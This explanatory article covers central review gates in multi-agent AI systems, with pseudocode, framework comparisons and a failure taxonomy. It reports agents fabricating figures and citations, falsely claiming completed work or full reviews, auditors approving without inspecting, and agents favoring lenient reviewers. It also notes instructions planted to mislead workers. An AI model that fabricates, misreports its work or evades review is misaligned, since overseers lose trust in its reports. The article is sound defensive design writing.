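# Central review of subagent work in multi-agent AI systems: how a required approval keeps unreviewed output from being accepted

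## Workers, reviewers and the rule that work must be approved

Central review is a way of organising a team of AI agents so that no agent's output counts as finished until a separate reviewer has approved it. The agents run on large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model becomes an agent when it can repeatedly call tools, such as web search, a file editor or a command line, and read the results. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) similarly defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop", and describes a research product in which one agent plans the work and creates others to search in parallel.

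For example, a user might ask for a report on heat-pump sales in five European countries. The agent that receives the request, called the orchestrator, assigns each country to a different agent and later combines the results. An ordinary program can also be the orchestrator. The five agents that research the countries are called workers, or subagents in most of the literature. Anthropic found that workers need a fairly detailed brief, with an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. When given vaguer instructions, some of its workers misread the task or repeated one another's searches.

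Four of the workers do their parts properly. The worker on Poland looks for last year's sales, finds nothing usable, and makes up a plausible number. It cites a trade association's web page that doesn't contain the number, and reports its part as done.

Research agents fail in this way. OPPO's AI Agent Team (2025), in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, sorted the failures in about 1,000 reports by that year's research agents. Over 39% of the failures arose during writing, notably when agents fabricated unsupported content that looked professional. Newer models have replaced most of those systems, so the percentage is dated, but this type of failure persists. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a working session in which the model Claude Fable 5 produced accurate tables from result files and, in the same tone, three invented claims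 about how the experiment worked. The human found the inventions only by questioning inconsistencies. This is a single anecdote, but it resembles the Polish problem, in which the invented number looks just like the researched ones.

### The Polish part under three rules

What happens next depends on the rule for acceptance, the step after which an output goes into the report as finished work.

Under self-certification, the worker's own declaration is enough. The worker on Poland said that its part was done, so the part goes in. This rule takes the least effort, but it is only as reliable as the workers' reports. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 such reports from real conversations between software developers and agents with the records of what the agents had done. In 162 of them (37.24%), at least one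 claim was false or unsupported. Self-certification would have accepted all 162, though the share with an outright falsehood is presumably lower, since "unsupported" also covers claims that merely went further than the evidence.

*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, contains a case that closely resembles the running example. The model Qwen3.6 declared its web-research agent complete and validated, with all citations resolving, one round after the benchmark's judge had reported no matching citations. Across the benchmark, all nine of the unsupported final reports claimed completion, while the records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but if the pattern holds, reviewers can believe a worker that says it could not finish and need to check only claims of completion.

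Suppose instead that the orchestrator merges whatever it receives. It can collect the five parts, even out the style and write a summary without opening the trade association's page. The summary may even give the Polish number more prominence, because a summary of five markets will naturally say which one grew fastest. The orchestrator might notice if the number were absurd, but no step requires it to check. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's own documentation for its model Opus 5, which acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". For the user this is hardly better than self-certification, since the worker's claim is still accepted without review and the merged text now hides which worker made it.

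Under central review, the Polish part goes first to a central auditor, which judges it against acceptance criteria set before the work began. One criterion might be that every figure must appear on the page cited for it. The auditor opens the page, doesn't find the number and rejects the part. The worker then has to find a real figure or state that it found none, and either would be acceptable.

Working systems follow this rule. In *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), Ma, Huang and colleagues split long computer tasks among a manager, an executor and an auditor that may inspect the results but not change them. The executor's report cannot by itself alter the record of what the team has achieved. The manager marks an item as completed only when clean evidence from the audit supports it. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes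 a data-analysis product with over 50 specialised agents, in which neither the agents that write code nor those that run it can declare their own success. Only a critic, the paper's term for a reviewer, can approve work, and rejected work goes back to the team that produced it.

### Coverage and catch rate

In the example above, the auditor opened the page, but the rule does not require it to. The auditor could have read the Polish part, found it fluent, seen a citation in the expected place and approved it. All five parts would then have passed review, and the report would contain the invented number.

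Review coverage is the share of accepted outputs that the auditor reviewed in their accepted form. The catch rate is the share of faulty outputs that the auditor rejects.

A review gate blocks acceptance of a part until it finds a recorded approval. It can guarantee that every accepted part has been reviewed, however poor the auditor is, if text can enter the report only after that exact text has been approved. An engineer can confirm this by reading the program. The approval must cover the exact text because agents keep editing their work. In one *AgentSWE* run, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a final program file that, according to the benchmark's record, differed from every version the model had run. If a worker edits its part after approval, the user could likewise receive text that nobody checked, and the gate has to prevent this.

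Requiring approval cannot guarantee what share of faults an auditor will catch. That share depends on the auditor, the kind of fault and how thoroughly the auditor checks. The only way to measure it is to give the auditor work with known faults and count how many it catches.

It is easy to find cases where every piece of work is reviewed but few faults are caught. *EAIR* (2026), a study of risks in companies' multi-agent systems, had several models audit the same 100 bundles of records. Every audit ran to completion, but according to its traces, one auditor model issued inspection commands, waited less than a second and returned clean verdicts before the output had arrived. An engineer at Anthropic, writing about the design of systems for long-running software projects, reports that in early runs his evaluator agent found real faults, then talked itself into thinking they were no big deal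 and approved the work. He had to rewrite its instructions over several rounds before it graded in a way he found reasonable, and subtle bugs still got past it. Catch rate is defined by rejections because an auditor can notice a fault, such as the missing number, and still approve the work.

Another difficulty is that an approval is itself a report about work done. Smyth and colleagues tested twelve models on review tasks that an auditor might face, such as a security audit of a billing service or the vetting of a set of mathematical proofs. All the files fitted within what each model could read at once. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, even on a lenient count that required only one distinctive line from each file. Of those incomplete runs, 80.4% ended in a final response that either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely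 claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read everything. None of these agents worked within an approval gate, so the figures don't measure any deployed auditor, but they do show that an auditor's claim to have checked the work is a weak guarantee, for the same reason that a worker's claim to have finished it is.

An invented example shows how coverage and catch rate combine. Suppose 100 reports like the one on heat pumps contain 500 parts, 100 of them faulty. Under self-certification, all 500 are accepted and 20% of the accepted work is faulty. Suppose instead that an auditor reviews everything and rejects 60 of the faulty parts, along with 20 of the 400 sound ones by mistake. Leaving resubmissions aside, 420 parts are accepted, 40 of them faulty, so the error rate among accepted work falls to about 9.5%. An auditor that never makes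 a mistake but reviews only a random half of the parts lets through the 50 faulty parts in the other half. In this example, the imperfect auditor with full coverage does slightly better than the perfect one with half coverage, but it would do worse if it caught fewer than half of the faulty parts.

The 20 sound parts rejected by mistake also matter, because an auditor that rejects everything has a perfect catch rate but delivers no reports. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a proposed protocol for auditing AI agents, therefore requires auditors to publish their sensitivity (the catch rate) and specificity (the share of sound work they pass) together "or not at all".

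### Arrangements that look similar

Multi-agent systems check and combine work in several ways that are easy to confuse with central review. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines the main designs. In its "independent" design, an aggregator acts purely as a merging orchestrator, joining the workers' outputs end to end without comparing them. In its "centralized" design, an orchestrator directs the workers over several rounds and may have the power to override them. A central orchestrator can also check the work, which gives it two jobs, but it is an auditor only if acceptance depends on its approval.

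An orchestrator that doesn't check its workers' outputs can also miss faults that arise only when those outputs are combined. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues give the example of two workers on a financial question, one using a fiscal year that ends in December and the other using one that ends in March. Each output is internally consistent, but the orchestrator receives two incompatible sets of figures without the assumptions behind them.

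Peer review spreads the checking among the workers. In the "decentralized" design of Kim and colleagues, every agent exchanges messages with every other in rounds of debate until they reach a consensus. In the example, the worker on France might read the Polish part and ask where the number came from, or it might be too busy with its own part to check. Five workers can apply five different standards, and an objection does not block anything unless somebody adds a rule to that effect. A system could cover all output by making peer approval compulsory, but the workers would then have power over one another's output. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, reports a warning from industry that once agents can approve each other's requests, the formal separation degenerates into self-approval.

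Majority voting takes the most common of several answers to the same question, but only one worker looked at Poland. The orchestrator could send Poland to three workers, at three times the price. This would probably expose a number that one of them had made up at random, but not an error that all three shared. An auditor can reject an answer on which all the workers agree, because it compares the work with a criterion and not with other answers. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues chose vetoes over votes for this reason, so that a critic with the right expertise can stop an output "even when consensus finds nothing wrong". Their system has separate critics for plans, code, charts and final outputs, each with its own veto. This is still central review, because "central" refers to the single rule that all work needs approval, however many reviewers apply it.

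The research product that Anthropic describes includes a step that is close to review. After the lead agent finishes its synthesis, a separate citation agent goes through the report and the source documents to find the passage that supports each claim. This agent is well placed to discover that the Polish number has no source. But Anthropic describes its task as attaching citations, not deciding whether the report may go out.

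### What the builders borrow from older practice

The people who build these systems justify them largely by analogy with human institutions. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues cite the independent financial audit, in which an outsider checks a company's accounts against standards that the accountants did not choose after doing the work. Jing cites separation of duties, which he traces to accounting and to control AC-5 in NIST SP 800-53, a United States government catalogue of security controls. It divides a sensitive process so that no one party controls all of it, which makes a second party necessary but does not make that party good at finding faults. In code inspection, programmers examine a colleague's code itself before it joins the product. The engineer at Anthropic compares his evaluator to code review and quality assurance, and he had it click through the running application as a user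 would, instead of reading the other agent's account of it. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues also draw on the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, which assumes that every layer of defence has holes but that several poor layers can still protect a system if their holes do not line up. This condition is hard for AI teams to meet. If the model that wrote the Polish number also reviews it, it may well miss the error. Mistakes that worker and reviewer tend to make on the same cases are called correlated errors. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues try to avoid them by running writers and critics on models from different companies. Ma and colleagues, in their main experiments, used the same model for all three roles and relied on a fresh context and direct inspection to keep the auditor independent.

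## How a mandatory review step is built

A review gate is ordinary software that keeps a status for each part of the job and changes it only under fixed conditions. In the heat-pump report, the Polish part starts as "assigned". It becomes "submitted" when the worker hands in a text, and "under review" when the gate passes that text to the auditor. The auditor's verdict changes the status to "rejected" or "approved". A rejected part goes back to the worker, which can submit again. An approved part can become "accepted", which means the gate copies it into the report.

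Most of the design lies in who may trigger each change.

| Change of state | Who can trigger it | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|
| new → assigned | the orchestrator | stores the brief and the acceptance criteria |
| any state before accepted → submitted | the worker that has the part | stores the full text and its fingerprint |
| submitted → under review | the gate itself | sends the stored text and the criteria to the auditor |
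| under review → approved or rejected | the auditor | logs the verdict, the reasons and the fingerprint of the text judged |
| approved → accepted | the gate, when the orchestrator asks | copies the approved version into the report |

A fingerprint, in practice a cryptographic hash, is a short string that a program computes from a text. Changing a single digit in the text produces a different fingerprint. In outline, the program looks like this:

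```
submit(caller, part, text):
    require caller == part.worker and part.state != ACCEPTED
    part.version = fingerprint(text)
    store(part.version, text)
    part.state = SUBMITTED

begin_review(part):                    # only the gate runs this
    require part.state == SUBMITTED
    part.state = UNDER_REVIEW
    send_to_auditor(part.version, load(part.version), part.criteria)

record_verdict(caller, part, version, verdict, reasons):
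    require caller == AUDITOR
    require part.state == UNDER_REVIEW and version == part.version
    write_log(part, version, verdict, reasons)
    part.state = APPROVED if verdict == "approve" else REJECTED

accept(part):                          # the orchestrator may ask
    require part.state == APPROVED
    report.add(load(part.version))
    part.state = ACCEPTED
```

Only one line of code marks a part as approved, and only the auditor can reach it, so an engineer can check how text could enter the report by reading very little code. The final function, which accepts the part, takes no text from its caller. It loads the version the auditor judged, so the orchestrator can request acceptance but can't substitute other text. If the worker submits a new version while the auditor is still reading the old one, the verdict no longer matches the current version, and the gate rejects the verdict.

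The auditor can't submit work. If it could rewrite the Polish part and then approve its own version, the system would be back to self-certification, just by a different agent. There is also no function for changing the criteria after the orchestrator has assigned a part. Otherwise, the orchestrator could relax them after a rejection and get the part approved without anyone improving it.

*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) uses the term "state contract" for the rules that settle who can modify a piece of work, how the system merges updates and where an interrupted run can resume. The routing rule, which picks the next agent to act, is a separate choice. A system can route every part of a report through a reviewer and still have a state contract that lets any agent write to the report.

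### Permission instead of instruction

The quickest way to add review to an existing system is to tell each worker, in its prompt, to send its text to the auditor and publish only after approval. A capable model will probably comply most of the time. But full coverage requires every worker to follow that instruction every time, including late in a long session or after a correction that seems too small to send back. A worker can also report a review that never took place. Given the unfaithful work reports that Yang and colleagues found, there is little reason to expect "the auditor approved this" to be more reliable than "all tests pass". Somebody can also interfere with review by planting an instruction on a web page, if the worker reads and obeys it.

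If the worker doesn't have permission to change or publish the report, review no longer depends on the worker following instructions. It has no tool that writes to the report and no password for the system that publishes it. If it tries to skip review because it forgot the rule or was misled by a web page, it gets an error message and the report doesn't change. The prompt should still explain how to submit work, because this reduces failed attempts, but a badly written prompt now wastes time instead of letting unreviewed work through.

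In the data-analysis product of Vijayaraghavan and colleagues, ordinary code, not a model, determines the next step when a plan is carried out. A writer agent therefore can't skip its critic by judging its own work good enough.

The builder has to block every way for unreviewed work to reach the final output, including some that are easy to overlook. A coding worker without a merge tool can still push its changes directly if it has a command line and stored credentials. An orchestrator that can edit the final document can paste in a part that the auditor rejected. *Guardrails and human review*, part of OpenAI's documentation for its agent-building toolkit, recommends putting the check next to the tool that has the side effect. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI also calls for limits on files, network access and identities that don't depend on a reviewer.

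### How unreviewed work still gets in

Even a gate with the right states and permissions can let unreviewed work through, usually by accident. For example, if the gate records only that the Poland part is approved, a worker can change a figure afterward and the new figure will enter the report unreviewed. Tying the approval to the fingerprint of the reviewed version prevents this, because any edit then returns the part to the submitted state.

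Common tools make it easy to build a review step that lets unreviewed output through. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* explains that an approval normally covers one specific call to a tool, but a developer can extend it to every later call to that tool in the same run. If the tool merges parts into the report, one extended approval lets every later merge in that run skip review. CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents, lets a developer chain several checks on a worker's output, each receiving the result of the one before. An example in its documentation checks the word count, then checks for profanity, then formats the text, so the next worker receives a text that differs from the one the checks passed. Reformatting is probably harmless, but it can drop a table row or a minus sign, and it could run before the checks with no extra work.

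A review can also fail to finish because the model provider has an outage or the review session hangs. A program that waits five minutes for objections and then proceeds treats silence as approval. OpenAI advises builders of cybersecurity workflows to "fail closed", meaning that the action stays blocked if the review times out or becomes unavailable. The same policy suits any gate that promises full coverage. An outage shouldn't count as a rejection either, because the worker would then start changing text in which nobody has found a fault. The part should wait until a reviewer is available.

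Partial failures are harder to notice. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system in which up to seven specialised AI reviewers and a coordinator check the company's code changes. Most of the specialists have five minutes, the code quality reviewer has ten, and after 25 minutes the system stops any that are still running. A security reviewer that runs out of time contributes no findings, just like one that finds no problems. If the coordinator looked only at findings, it could approve a change that no reviewer had checked for security. A gate can prevent this by listing the expected verdicts and recording any that don't arrive as missing, rather than as reviews that found no problems.

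When a model is overloaded, Cloudflare falls back to the previous generation of the same family. If the system can't fetch a template during start-up, the review goes ahead without it. Both choices let reviews continue, but they change the reviewing model or its instructions, so the log should record the model and criteria behind each approval. Cloudflare also detects and retries reviews cut off by the model's output limit, since these may contain no objections only because the objections were in the missing part.

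The review is also weak if the auditor sees only a worker's summary. The Polish worker might write in its summary that it found last year's sales in the trade association's statistics, and attach the citation. The auditor could then check only whether this sounds right. The gate should send the auditor the stored text, and the auditor needs tools to open the sources. In *Outcomes*, a guide to a feature of Anthropic's agent platform, Nowicki and Bhat (2026) build nearly the auditor that the heat-pump report needs. A writer drafts a research brief with citations, and a grader opens every web address and checks every quotation before the brief can pass.

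The auditor is better off without the worker's reasoning, however. GitLab, which makes software for storing and reviewing code, warns that a reviewer sharing the author's assumptions will find the same things plausible and miss the same edge cases. It recommends using a different model, or at least a separate session with no access to how the author reached the result. The worker's text can also contain instructions aimed at the reviewer, intentionally or not. Cloudflare uses tags to mark the sections of its coordinator's prompt, and it strips those tags from engineers' descriptions so that a description can't be mistaken for part of the system's own instructions.

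Long outputs are also hard to review in full. The agents that Smyth and colleagues tested often left files unopened even though everything fitted within the model's limit, and a larger output won't fit at all. When an output exceeds the limit, Cloudflare doesn't try another model, since it would have the same limit. GitLab recommends keeping each change small and separating mechanical edits from changes in behaviour. A gate can keep changes small by refusing submissions above a set size. It can also compare the list of submitted files with the auditor's trace and refuse an approval while any file remains unopened. This doesn't show that the auditor understood the files, but it checks that the auditor opened them without relying on the auditor's own report.

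Some systems deliberately exclude files from review. Cloudflare removes lock files (machine-written lists of the exact versions of outside libraries), copies of other people's code and most generated files before its reviewers see a change. It keeps database migrations, which alter how a system stores its data but which tools often mark as generated. Removing files is a sensible way to reduce the reviewers' work, but those files still enter the codebase with the rest of the change. Unless another check covers them, they are accepted without review, and a changed lock file can bring in a different version of an outside library.

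Finally, an auditor can approve all five country parts without seeing the combined report. If the worker covering France counts air-to-air units as heat pumps and the worker covering Poland doesn't, both parts can pass while the comparison between the two countries is wrong. The report also includes the orchestrator's summary, which no worker submitted and no auditor read. The remedy is to treat the combined report as another output to be reviewed, with its own fingerprint and criteria, such as consistent definitions and years across countries. The gate then releases only the approved report to the user.

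This final check needs information that the separate pieces of work may not include. Krishnamaneni recommends recording where each piece of evidence came from and which sources several workers share, since a shared source can explain why they all made the same mistake. Even with these records, the auditor can't inspect everything the work affects. Cloudflare acknowledges that its reviewers can flag a change to the interface between two systems but can't verify that every other system relying on that interface has been updated.

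### Team of Rivals: a veto for every critic

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues combine most of these measures in one product. A user might ask it to match a quarter's invoices against recorded expenses. A planner works out which data sources the job needs and writes a step-by-step plan that includes the acceptance criteria. The user must approve the plan and its criteria before the system runs anything.

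Setting the criteria before the work starts stops the team from adjusting them to fit whatever it has produced. Having a person approve the criteria guards against a plan based on a misunderstanding of what the user wanted. Later critics can't catch this error because they can only check the work against the criteria they have, so they will approve a correct answer to the wrong question. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues list this among the faults that got past all their critics.

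Once the user approves, a small team carries out each step. A writer produces code, an executor runs it, and critics judge the result. Each critic has a veto in its own field, so approval must be unanimous. Passing the automated tests isn't enough, because code can pass every test and still fail to meet the criteria.

After a rejection, the team tries again without drawing up a new plan. In one run on nine invoices, the critic found that the extracted data lacked invoice numbers, and the team needed four iterations to satisfy it. The manager above the team receives only the final approved output. This keeps its context short, but the manager can't tell whether work passed on the first attempt or the sixth, and six attempts might be a good reason for a closer look. The session log keeps the history, so a person can trace a result back through the agents that produced it.

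Writers start on fast, cheap models, and the system moves them to more capable ones only after a critic rejects their work. Writers and critics normally run on models from different providers. The product can switch providers to keep running during an outage, but the switch may put a writer and its critic on the same provider. The team then loses that diversity, while every approval still looks normal. A builder who relies on this diversity should have the gate check that the providers differ.

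When retries don't help, the system escalates the problem. It first brings in larger models if critics disagree or the standard agents fail. If the team keeps failing, the user has to revise the plan. The system immediately sends the user any breach of policy or of a security limit, and any contradiction between critics that it can't resolve. Whoever receives such a case needs to find out why the team is stuck. GitLab distinguishes an agent that lacks information somebody could give it from an agent that can't yet do the work however much information it has, and more retries are unlikely to fix either problem.

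A weak point of this design is that its critics don't see the full data. To keep large and sensitive data sets away from the language models, all agents work from summaries, table structures and sample rows, while the full data stay in a separate environment where the code runs. This is less risky than relying on a worker's account of its own work, because code computes many of the summaries from the real data and agents can request further samples and outliers. But a critic that doesn't know what to ask for can miss a fault in the rows it never saw, so its approval covers only what it has seen.

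### Cloudflare: one coordinator and a human override

At Cloudflare, a coordinator decides on each change. Specialist reviewers only report findings, in areas such as security, performance, documentation and compliance with the company's engineering standards. The number of reviewers depends on the size and sensitivity of the change. Each has instructions on what to flag and what to ignore, and the company has found the latter at least as important. The security reviewer, for example, ignores theoretical risks that would need unlikely preconditions.

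Every finding carries one of three grades. A critical finding would cause an outage or create a vulnerability an attacker could exploit, a warning describes a measurable regression or a concrete risk, and a suggestion is an improvement worth considering. The coordinator merges duplicates, moves misplaced findings to the right category and drops those it considers speculative or wrong, reading the source code when it is unsure. Under Cloudflare's fixed rubric, it then approves a change that has only suggestions, or some warnings without risk to production. It revokes any earlier approval if several warnings form a risky pattern, and a single critical finding blocks the merge.

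Cloudflare's arrangement is explicitly biased towards approval, whereas in the Team of Rivals one critic's objection is enough to block approval. Cloudflare's coordinator can downgrade or discard a specialist's finding even when the specialist is right about a serious flaw. In return, engineers don't have to answer false alarms from seven reviewers. Which arrangement is better depends on whether specialists raise false alarms more often than the coordinator discards real findings, and a builder can only learn that by testing both arrangements on work with known faults. Cloudflare uses its strongest models for the coordinator, which makes sense given how much depends on its decisions.

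When an engineer pushes new commits, the system reviews the change again. The coordinator receives its own previous comments and must repeat every finding that remains unfixed, so unresolved objections carry over to the new review. This handles edits after approval, provided that nobody can merge between the new commit and the new verdict. A gate that checks fingerprints would prevent such a merge, but one that relied on revoking approvals afterwards would still leave time for it.

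Engineers can also resolve a finding by replying "won't fix" or "acknowledged". If an engineer disagrees with a finding, the coordinator reads the argument and either drops the finding or argues back. This is reasonable for engineers who are responsible for their own code, and Cloudflare doesn't regard the system as a replacement for human review. Copying the rule into a team of AI workers would be a mistake, because a worker could then approve its own output by replying "acknowledged" to every finding.

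A human reviewer can also override Cloudflare's system by commenting "break glass", which approves the change regardless of what the AI reviewers found. Cloudflare built this for urgent fixes and model provider outages, and it counts every use. A strict gate can allow such an override as long as the record separates it from real approvals, for example with a state called "accepted by override". Otherwise the log would overstate how many changes passed review. The gate must also verify that a person wrote the comment, since an agent working through an engineer's account could post it too.

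### Advisory and blocking review

A review is advisory if work can go ahead despite its findings, and blocking if it can't. The same reviewer can do both kinds, because they differ in how the gate handles the verdict. Reimann's *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI* describes how the company moves a rule from advisory to blocking. Its engineering standards are set out in more than 60 documents, with requirements worded as SHOULD or MUST. Once the owner of a subject area approves a document, the AI reviewer can flag deviations from it, but only as recommendations. The document then has to be promoted separately to "enforced" before the reviewer can withhold approval or block the merge over a breach of a MUST requirement.

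Before a new rule can block work, the waiting period gives teams time to adapt and offers an easy way to find out how often the rule would have stopped sound work. By Reimann's count, the reviewer withheld approval over almost 16,000 of close to 230,000 flagged deviations, so the great majority of findings were advisory.

A missing approval blocks a merge only if the codebase requires that approval, and this requirement is set outside the reviewer. Teams at Cloudflare turn the reviewer on by adding a few lines to a configuration file in their own code repository. Anyone who can edit such a file could remove the lines, unless the company protects them. If agents can edit the file, the builder has to prevent them from doing so, as with the report itself.

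Another of Cloudflare's AI reviewers examines technical designs before coding begins. It leaves a note on the document, and the engineers decide what to do about it. For reports on severe incidents, however, Cloudflare requires AI review, and a report doesn't count as complete until its author has addressed every finding.

### What common frameworks provide

Few teams write an agent system from scratch. In November 2026, Krishnamaneni audited the official documentation of four widely used toolkits (LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and the OpenAI Agents SDK). Each supports a supervisor that directs other agents. In LangGraph and the OpenAI SDK, a lead agent calls the others as tools. CrewAI has a manager for the whole crew, and AutoGen has a component that selects who speaks next. These features don't determine when work counts as finished. Krishnamaneni writes, "The application still needs a rule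 for accepting a verdict." The audit covers what the documentation offers and didn't test whether the features work. Microsoft has since archived AutoGen and sends new projects to its Agent Framework.

Most approval steps in the toolkits apply to an action about to happen, such as cancelling an order or writing a file. In the OpenAI SDK, a developer marks a tool as needing approval. When an agent calls it, the run pauses and hands the pending call to the application, which approves or rejects it and resumes the run. A developer can mark a worker in the same way if the lead agent calls it as a tool. This pause is easy to mistake for a review of the worker's output, but it comes before the worker starts, so approving the call permits the delegation and leaves the result unreviewed.

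The SDK's automatic output checks don't fill the gap either. OpenAI notes that they run only for the agent that produces the final output, so in a team with a lead agent they would check the finished report but not the five workers' individual parts. A builder can still use these pieces to require review by making acceptance a tool call. The application provides one tool that adds a part to the report, takes the part's full text as an input, and requires approval for each call. Each time the run pauses for approval, the application sends the text to the auditor and passes on the verdict. Since a normal approval covers only that one call, it applies only to that exact text.

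LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, offers a similar pause in which the reviewer can approve the call, edit it, reject it, or respond in the tool's place. For a gate, the builder should permit only approving and rejecting. An auditor that edits a part writes text that nobody else has checked. A refusal sent as a response is worse, because the system treats it as a successful tool result, and the worker may proceed as if its part had been accepted.

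Developers can choose to pause only the calls that meet a condition, but a call may then run even after a reviewer rejects it. The program checks the condition again after the reviewer answers, and if the result has changed, it ignores the answer and runs the tool. LangChain warns developers to write conditions that always give the same result for the same call. A condition such as "pause while fewer than five parts are in the report" would break that rule. In the mode LangChain recommends for new agents, a request that nobody answers stays pending and is not treated as approved.

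CrewAI comes closest to a check on finished work. Its task guardrails examine an agent's output before the next task receives it. If the output fails, it goes back to the agent with an explanation, up to a set number of retries. A guardrail can be a program or a plain-language description of what to look for. With a description, CrewAI uses the worker's own model as the judge, so a model that made up a number would also be the one checking it. For a more independent check, a builder can write a program that calls a different model. CrewAI's *How is task execution handled in the hierarchical process?* describes another mode, in which a manager agent both delegates tasks and validates them. This creates a conflict of interest, because the agent reviewing the work is also responsible for getting the job finished.

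Anthropic's agent platform includes a ready-made reviewer. The developer describes what success looks like, and a separate grader judges the output against that description. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, the grader works in its own context window so that the worker's reasoning doesn't influence it, and it sends the work back with a note of what needs to change. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, also defines events for when a subagent finishes and when a task is being marked as completed, which are natural places to attach a check.

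The application must check that the grader returned "satisfied" before delivering the work, because a session can also end without approval. According to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the session also ends when the grader returns "failed", which means the description doesn't fit the work. If the worker uses up its allowed attempts, the session ends after one final turn that the grader doesn't evaluate. An application that delivers whatever is there when the session stops could therefore deliver unapproved work.

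## What failed runs show about work that nobody else checked

Researchers have learned much of what they know about how agent teams fail by reading traces, which record the messages, tool calls and results of a run. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of seven popular multi-agent frameworks into a taxonomy that papers from 2026 still use.

Expert annotators read 150 traces, which averaged over 15,000 lines each, and built a list of 14 failure modes from scratch as they went. Three annotators then labelled the same traces independently to test whether different people would apply the list the same way. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, but this test covered only 15 traces.

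The percentages that people quote from the study come from a larger set of 1,642 traces, and a language model labeled most of them. Its agreement with the human experts (a kappa of 0.77) was somewhat lower than their agreement with one another. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, gives another reason to treat such labels as rough: several models judged the same final answers, with the correct answer beside them, and still disagreed about what had gone wrong. Faulty runs also often finish without an error message that would identify the problem.

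The table gives each mode's share of all the failures that the study labelled, so the shares add up to 100%. One run can contribute several failures. The last column is this report's addition to the data from Cemri and colleagues. It sorts the modes by what a reviewer could do after seeing only the finished output and the acceptance criteria, and some of the placements are debatable.

| Group | What the agents do | Share | A reviewer at the end |
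|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | break a requirement of the task | 11.8% | can catch it |
| | step outside their assigned role | 1.5% | sees the effects late |
| | repeat steps they have already completed | 15.7% | sees the effects late |
| | lose earlier parts of the conversation | 2.8% | sees the effects late |
| | fail to recognise when to stop | 12.4% | sees the effects late |
| Misalignment between agents (32.4%) | restart a conversation for no reason | 2.2% | sees the effects late |
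| | guess at an unclear brief instead of asking | 6.8% | can't catch it if the criteria are equally unclear |
| | drift away from the task | 7.4% | sees the effects late |
| | keep useful information from another agent | 0.85% | sees the effects late |
| | ignore what another agent contributed | 1.9% | sees the effects late |
| | act against their own reasoning | 13.2% | can often catch it |
| Task verification (23.5%) | stop before the work is done | 6.2% | can catch it |
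| | skip the check, or check only part | 8.2% | can catch it |
| | check the work and get the verdict wrong | 9.1% | can catch it by checking better |

An April 2025 version of the paper put the first two groups at 42% and 37%, which is why other figures are in circulation. Well over half of the first group consists of agents repeating steps or not noticing that they should stop, but that version called the group "specification issues", which sounds as if users had described their tasks badly.

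The systems in the study ran on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, which newer models have long since replaced, so the percentages have probably changed. But more recent cases show that all three kinds of verification failure still occur.

### Three ways for a check to fail

Premature termination means agents stop before they have met the objective. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days to write a publishable machine-learning paper. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer returned another rejection. Under self-certification, that declaration would have been enough for the paper to be accepted. A review gate can keep the rejected paper from counting as finished, although it can't make the agent continue working.

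The second failure is missing or incomplete verification. ChatDev, one of the seven frameworks, imitates a software company, with agents acting as managers, programmers, reviewers and testers. It produced a chess program that passed its checks because the code compiled, but no agent played the game to see whether it followed the rules of chess. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a newer case in which forecasting agents worked in sequence. The later agents never checked whether the earlier agents' evidence had any substance, and the final output was a confident probability.

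In the third failure, incorrect verification, somebody checks the work but reaches the wrong verdict. The auditor might open the trade association's page, find a Polish figure for the wrong year and approve the part. The research agents of Kirgis and colleagues had a similar problem. They could send their drafts to several AI reviewing tools, and the most lenient tool recommended accepting early drafts while the others reviewed them far less favorably. Both agents gave the lenient verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports. This is a reason to let the gate choose the auditor, since a worker that can choose among reviewers can keep the verdict it prefers.

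A mandatory review step handles the first two failures much better than the third. If nothing enters the report without approval, a reviewer at least has to look at work that stopped early or skipped its check. These two modes make up 14.4% of the labelled failures. Incorrect verification, at 9.1%, depends on how often reviewers catch errors, which a gate doesn't improve. The chess program falls between these cases. Compiling the code is a limited check, so a gate that required only a recorded approval would have let the program through. The approval criteria would have had to include playing a legal game from start to finish.

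### What a reviewer at the end could catch

On the sorting in the table, a final reviewer could have caught just under half of the labelled failures, the ones that leave a visible fault in the output. For instance, ChatDev received a request for a chess game that accepts moves in standard notation, such as "Qd4", and built one that expects pairs of coordinates. A reviewer could see the difference by comparing the game with the request. The category is least certain for the largest of these modes, in which an agent reasons correctly and then does something else. A reviewer can find the fault if the action left a wrong number in a file, but there may be nothing to find if the agent only took a detour. Moving this mode to the next category would lower the share that a reviewer could catch to about 35%.

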